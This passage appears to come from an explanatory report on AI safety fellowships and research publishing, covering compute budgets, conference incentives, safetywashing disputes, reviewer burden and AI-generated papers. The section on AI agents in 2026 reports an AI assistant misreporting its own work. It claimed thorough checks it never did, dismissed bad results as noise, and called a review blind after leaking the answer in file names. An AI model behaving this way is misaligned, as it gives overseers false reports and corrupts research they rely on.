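MATS has responded to the shortage of time mainly by lengthening the extension, though the higher publication rate of fellows who stay is only weak evidence that this helped. A longer extension also doesn't remove deadline pressure. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, MATS imposed little or no formal structure on the 2024 extension and let fellows start late. The NeurIPS deadline was probably the firmest one many of them had.

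The larger computing budgets address a real problem. The winter 2026 fellow had expected to pay for experiments out of an ordinary salary but found this largely impossible. MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week, and the fellow and a teammate asked for another $3,000. A few fellows training models by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) spent more than $40,000 in three months. A technical fellow in the winter 2027 cohort can spend up to about $44,000 over 12 weeks, which would cover most of these projects.

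MATS does not appear to have published evidence on whether bigger budgets lead to better papers. Bigger budgets should make it easier to repeat an experiment or test a second model, which reviewers often ask for. But a fellow could also spend the money on a larger number of hasty experiments.

Some programs have become more flexible about what fellows produce. Anthropic no longer asks every fellow for a first-author paper, which makes it easier to drop a weak one. MATS lets fellows in its theory track finish with a technical report, a conceptual write-up or a formal result instead of a paper.

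### Do conferences reward the right research?

AI Safety Camp's organizers go further and argue that newcomers shouldn't aim for prestigious conferences at all. Remmelt Ellen, who co-founded the camp, made this case in a forum discussion about its funding. Ellen argued that conferences don't necessarily select for research that helps prevent human extinction, and that most groundbreaking AI safety work did not first appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A program can also pursue prestige simply to attract busy mentors and selective grantmakers. Ellen would use published papers only as a rough check, and would worry if the camp's output fell from one year to the next.

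The critic Ellen was answering had looked up the camp's recent papers and found only two from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a NeurIPS workshop. The critic thought peer review is a basic check that work is new, clearly explained and above some minimum standard, at least in subjects conferences already care about. Interpretability was becoming one of them. Conferences also let newcomers meet experienced researchers and learn about the wider field, and the critic had found ICML and NeurIPS very helpful for this.

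They also disagreed about how productive the camp was. The critic estimated that a team of four had put 24 weeks of full-time work into one forum post, and thought the result slightly worse than a post the critic had written in nine weeks. A member of the team replied that each of them had worked about ten hours a week, for a total of 12 to 15 full-time weeks, and that as beginners they had spent much of that time learning. Four people working ten hours a week for 12 weeks is equivalent to 12 weeks of full-time work, so the critic's estimate was probably about twice the true figure.

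Ellen is right that conferences don't select for reducing catastrophic risk. In explaining its submission rules for 2027, ICLR says that reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is significant, and that significance is entirely subjective and depends on a research community's taste. A paper could therefore be sound and useful for safety but still lose to one that machine learning researchers find more interesting. A reader of Transformer gave the example of Palisade, an AI safety nonprofit, whose research the reader thought academics didn't find interesting. (The same reader claimed that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, which MATS's own alumni survey does not support.)

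The history of the field is weaker evidence for Ellen's view. Important ideas can begin outside conferences and still benefit from being turned into papers later. The sparse autoencoder work, for example, became much more convincing once researchers added comparisons with simpler methods for the paper. A conference can provide this kind of check, as long as fellows and mentors decide for themselves whether the question matters for safety.

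### When a safety fellowship's papers are not about safety

In summer 2025, an Anthropic researcher encouraged LessWrong readers to apply to the Anthropic Fellows Program and praised the quality of its research. One reader replied that two papers from the latest round were not mainly about AI safety. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* showed that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason for longer, and only one of its sections was about safety. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* described a way to train models without labeled examples, which the reader thought would mostly help companies build more capable AI.

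The second paper tested whether its method made a model more truthful, helpful and harmless. The reader objected to the tests. A model can do well on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, without being honest. Alpaca consists almost entirely of innocent requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle, so it isn't much of a test of harmlessness. The method works by making a model's answers consistent with one another, but a model with bad goals can also be perfectly consistent.

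Another commenter didn't dispute this assessment but wasn't troubled by it, arguing that research depends on a few successes and that projects often change direction. The commenter thought it would be a good ratio if about a sixth of a program's papers were not mainly about safety and another sixth were useful for both safety and capabilities. The commenter also questioned whether fellows should leave months of work unpublished, since they would have nothing to show for their time and any findings relevant to safety would be lost.

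The argument about hits is a good reason to start risky projects, but it doesn't show that every unexpected result belongs in a safety program's list of papers. The point about lost findings is stronger, because other researchers can easily ignore an irrelevant paper, and a partly relevant one may still help someone. The critic was also reasonable to ask that applicants to a program with "safety" in its description know beforehand that they might have to work on something else.

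The discussion then turned to motives. The critic suggested that describing capabilities research as safety research was "safetywashing," but later said they weren't alleging deliberate deception. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that people should routinely be suspicious of safety research from a company with billions of dollars at stake. Researchers can follow such incentives without noticing, so their sincerity is weak evidence that the incentives haven't affected their work. A defender of the papers' supervisors knew several of them, was confident that they cared about safety, and thought an honest mistake was a simpler explanation than corrupted motives. The defender conceded that junior people who want a job might not stand up to a more experienced mentor.

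That concession matters for fellowships because Anthropic hires many of its own fellows. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes more direct pressure at OpenAI, where a former employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for unflattering implications. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start. This doesn't show that Anthropic treats its fellows' papers the same way. The whole argument also covers only about six papers from one round, too few to establish how often the program's research drifts away from safety.

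### Would a forum post do?

Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said that by the time an important paper reaches a conference, most people have already seen it on Twitter.

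A preprint solves most of Hobbhahn's problem, since researchers can post one as soon as it is ready, without waiting for a conference's decision. It doesn't solve Hilton's, because writing one can still take weeks, as it did for the GPT-2 steering paper. For a small result that mainly interests other alignment researchers, a post is probably the better choice. Some fellows still write posts. In October 2026, a fellow in the winter cohort's extension posted *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a theoretical study of people whose present and future selves work against each other, on LessWrong.

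ICLR argues that the prospect of review encourages researchers to make their findings as robust and complete as possible before anyone else reads them. The four projects described earlier support this, although forum commenters had asked for some of the improvements in the papers.

Papers also reach people who would never read a forum. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has written that some of LessWrong's unsupported claims lead established academics to dismiss the people who post there. Academics and forum researchers each miss some of the other's work. According to Transformer, language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods. A fellow who has to write a related-work section is more likely to discover that someone already had the idea.

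When Krueger asked alignment researchers why they didn't publish in the usual places, they gave three main reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Fellowships can help with the second, because mentors know what reviewers expect.

A paper gives employers a way to judge someone they have never met. ICLR acknowledges that universities and funders use publication as an early sign of quality because the value of research may take years to become clear. The sign is unreliable, but without it, employers would rely even more on references and personal connections, which favor people who already know someone in the field.

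### The burden on reviewers

Reviewers have to read all these papers. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized Kevin Zhu, a recent Berkeley graduate who claimed to have published 113 papers on AI in one year. Farid said he couldn't carefully read 100 papers in a year. According to Futurism, Zhu's company Algoverse charges high school and college students $3,325 for a 12-week online course and expects them to submit work to AI conferences, and many of these students are Zhu's co-authors.

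Zhu replied on LessWrong that Algoverse's AI Safety Fellowship is separate from its paid course, free to participants, and funded by philanthropic organizations. Zhu also defended the paid course, saying that tuition covers mentorship and computing for students who have no realistic access to a university laboratory. That fairly answers the charge that students get nothing for their money, but it doesn't help the reviewers. One critic counted Zhu as a co-author on 10 of the 223 papers (4.5%) at one NeurIPS workshop in 2025.

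The larger safety fellowships add very little to the main conferences' workload. If MATS had submitted all 215 publications in its history to ICML in 2026, they would have made up less than 1% of the submissions. The effect on specialist workshops may be larger. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers a favorite subject of fellows, received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Single-author papers rose from 9% to 24% of the total over the same period. Most fellows write with a mentor, so fellowships are unlikely to explain that part of the increase.

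ICLR has responded with limits on submissions. At its 2026 conference, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review papers. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a qualified reviewer among their authors. For 2027, each author may submit only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors, and nobody may be an author on more than 20 papers.

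These rules should hardly affect a MATS fellow with an established mentor, whose name on the paper would normally satisfy the first rule. They matter more at programs where last year's fellows supervise this year's beginners. A supervisor who has never published at a major conference could submit one team's paper but not three, unless a more senior researcher joined the other teams. ICLR recognizes that this creates an incentive for "gift authorships," in which a qualified reviewer lends their name to a paper they didn't work on. The rule gives fellows another reason to list a mentor who contributed little as an author.

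Transactions on Machine Learning Research, a journal, chose a different limit after single-author submissions increased 13-fold in a year. Each researcher gets an annual allowance, and a paper uses less of it when it has more authors. A researcher can submit two papers a year alone, or nine with eight co-authors on each, which gives authors a reason to add names. Active reviewers get twice the allowance, which rewards people for reviewing.

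### What AI agents changed in 2026

AI agents have made it much faster to run experiments and draft papers, so checking is now a larger share of the work. The winter 2026 fellow used Anthropic's Claude to write software tools, run experiments and produce interactive charts, and recommended using more copies of it. But Claude was bad at judging its own work. It would report that it had thoroughly checked a dataset when it had only searched for likely words. It also dismissed unfavorable results as noise and made claims that the experiments didn't support.

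In the clearest example, the fellow wanted a second copy of Claude to work out, without any hints, what behavior some examples had in common. The first copy often gave away the answer by putting the behavior's name, such as sycophancy, in the file name, and then reported that the review had been blind. A fellow who trusted that report could easily have put a worthless test into a paper.

This is one person's experience, and newer models may make these mistakes less often. The fellow hadn't tried other companies' models and only recognized the pattern late in the program. The solutions were mostly simple. The fellow wrote a small program that made the training data easier to read, and planned to have Claude and OpenAI's Codex review each other's work. The fellow also advised others to include sample prompts and data at the end of their weekly presentations so mentors could look at them.

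Mentors' time has not grown with the number of experiments. Turner and Cloud's fellows had just under an hour a week to present their results, and sometimes learned that they had spent a day on an experiment that could never have worked. If an AI agent lets a fellow run five times as many experiments, the mentor has a fifth as long to think about each one. Agents also weaken the argument that the field mainly needs people to carry out senior researchers' ideas. An alumnus of two MATS cohorts argued that because AI can now do much of the implementation, MATS should put more weight on how well applicants understand the problem.

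Some researchers submit papers to conferences without checking them. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero, which makes tools for detecting AI text, had found references to nonexistent papers in work accepted by NeurIPS. About half of these papers appeared to be AI-generated or to have used AI heavily. In its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS found that 273 of 969 submissions (28%) got the highest possible score from the AI text detector Pangram. That score means Pangram flagged every passage, though AI did not necessarily write every word.

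In 2026, the organizers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop ran the same detector, Pangram, on their 801 submissions. They were experts in the subject, but often read an abstract three times without understanding its claim. They rejected 59 papers before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the references were egregiously fabricated. Over 90% of the papers they chose to highlight had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-written, while rejected papers had the most text flagged. AI writing may not have made the rejected papers bad, since inexperienced researchers may rely on it more. Pangram also detects only the style of the text, not whether AI ran the experiments.

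Reviewers use AI too. Pangram flagged half of the workshop's reviews as at least partly AI-generated, and 17% as entirely AI-generated. Among 24 heavily AI-generated papers that received both human and AI-generated reviews, recommendation scores were on average 1.38 points higher in the AI-generated reviews. The sample is small, but it suggests that careless papers now have a better chance of getting past reviewers who let AI write their reviews.

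For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on how the authors used AI. They must disclose whether AI helped to propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret results or prove mathematical claims, but disclosing help with drafting or editing the text is only recommended. Authors are responsible for any serious falsehood a language model produces, and ICLR may reject the paper for breaking its code of ethics. Forums can have similar norms without a formal policy. For example, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* begins by disclosing that AI helped substantially with its mathematics.

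After the decisions, ICLR also publishes every submission, including rejected papers, with its authors' names. The policy is older than the current wave of AI writing, but ICLR considers it especially valuable now. If fellows rush out a weak paper to improve their publication record, future employers may be able to read it and its reviews.
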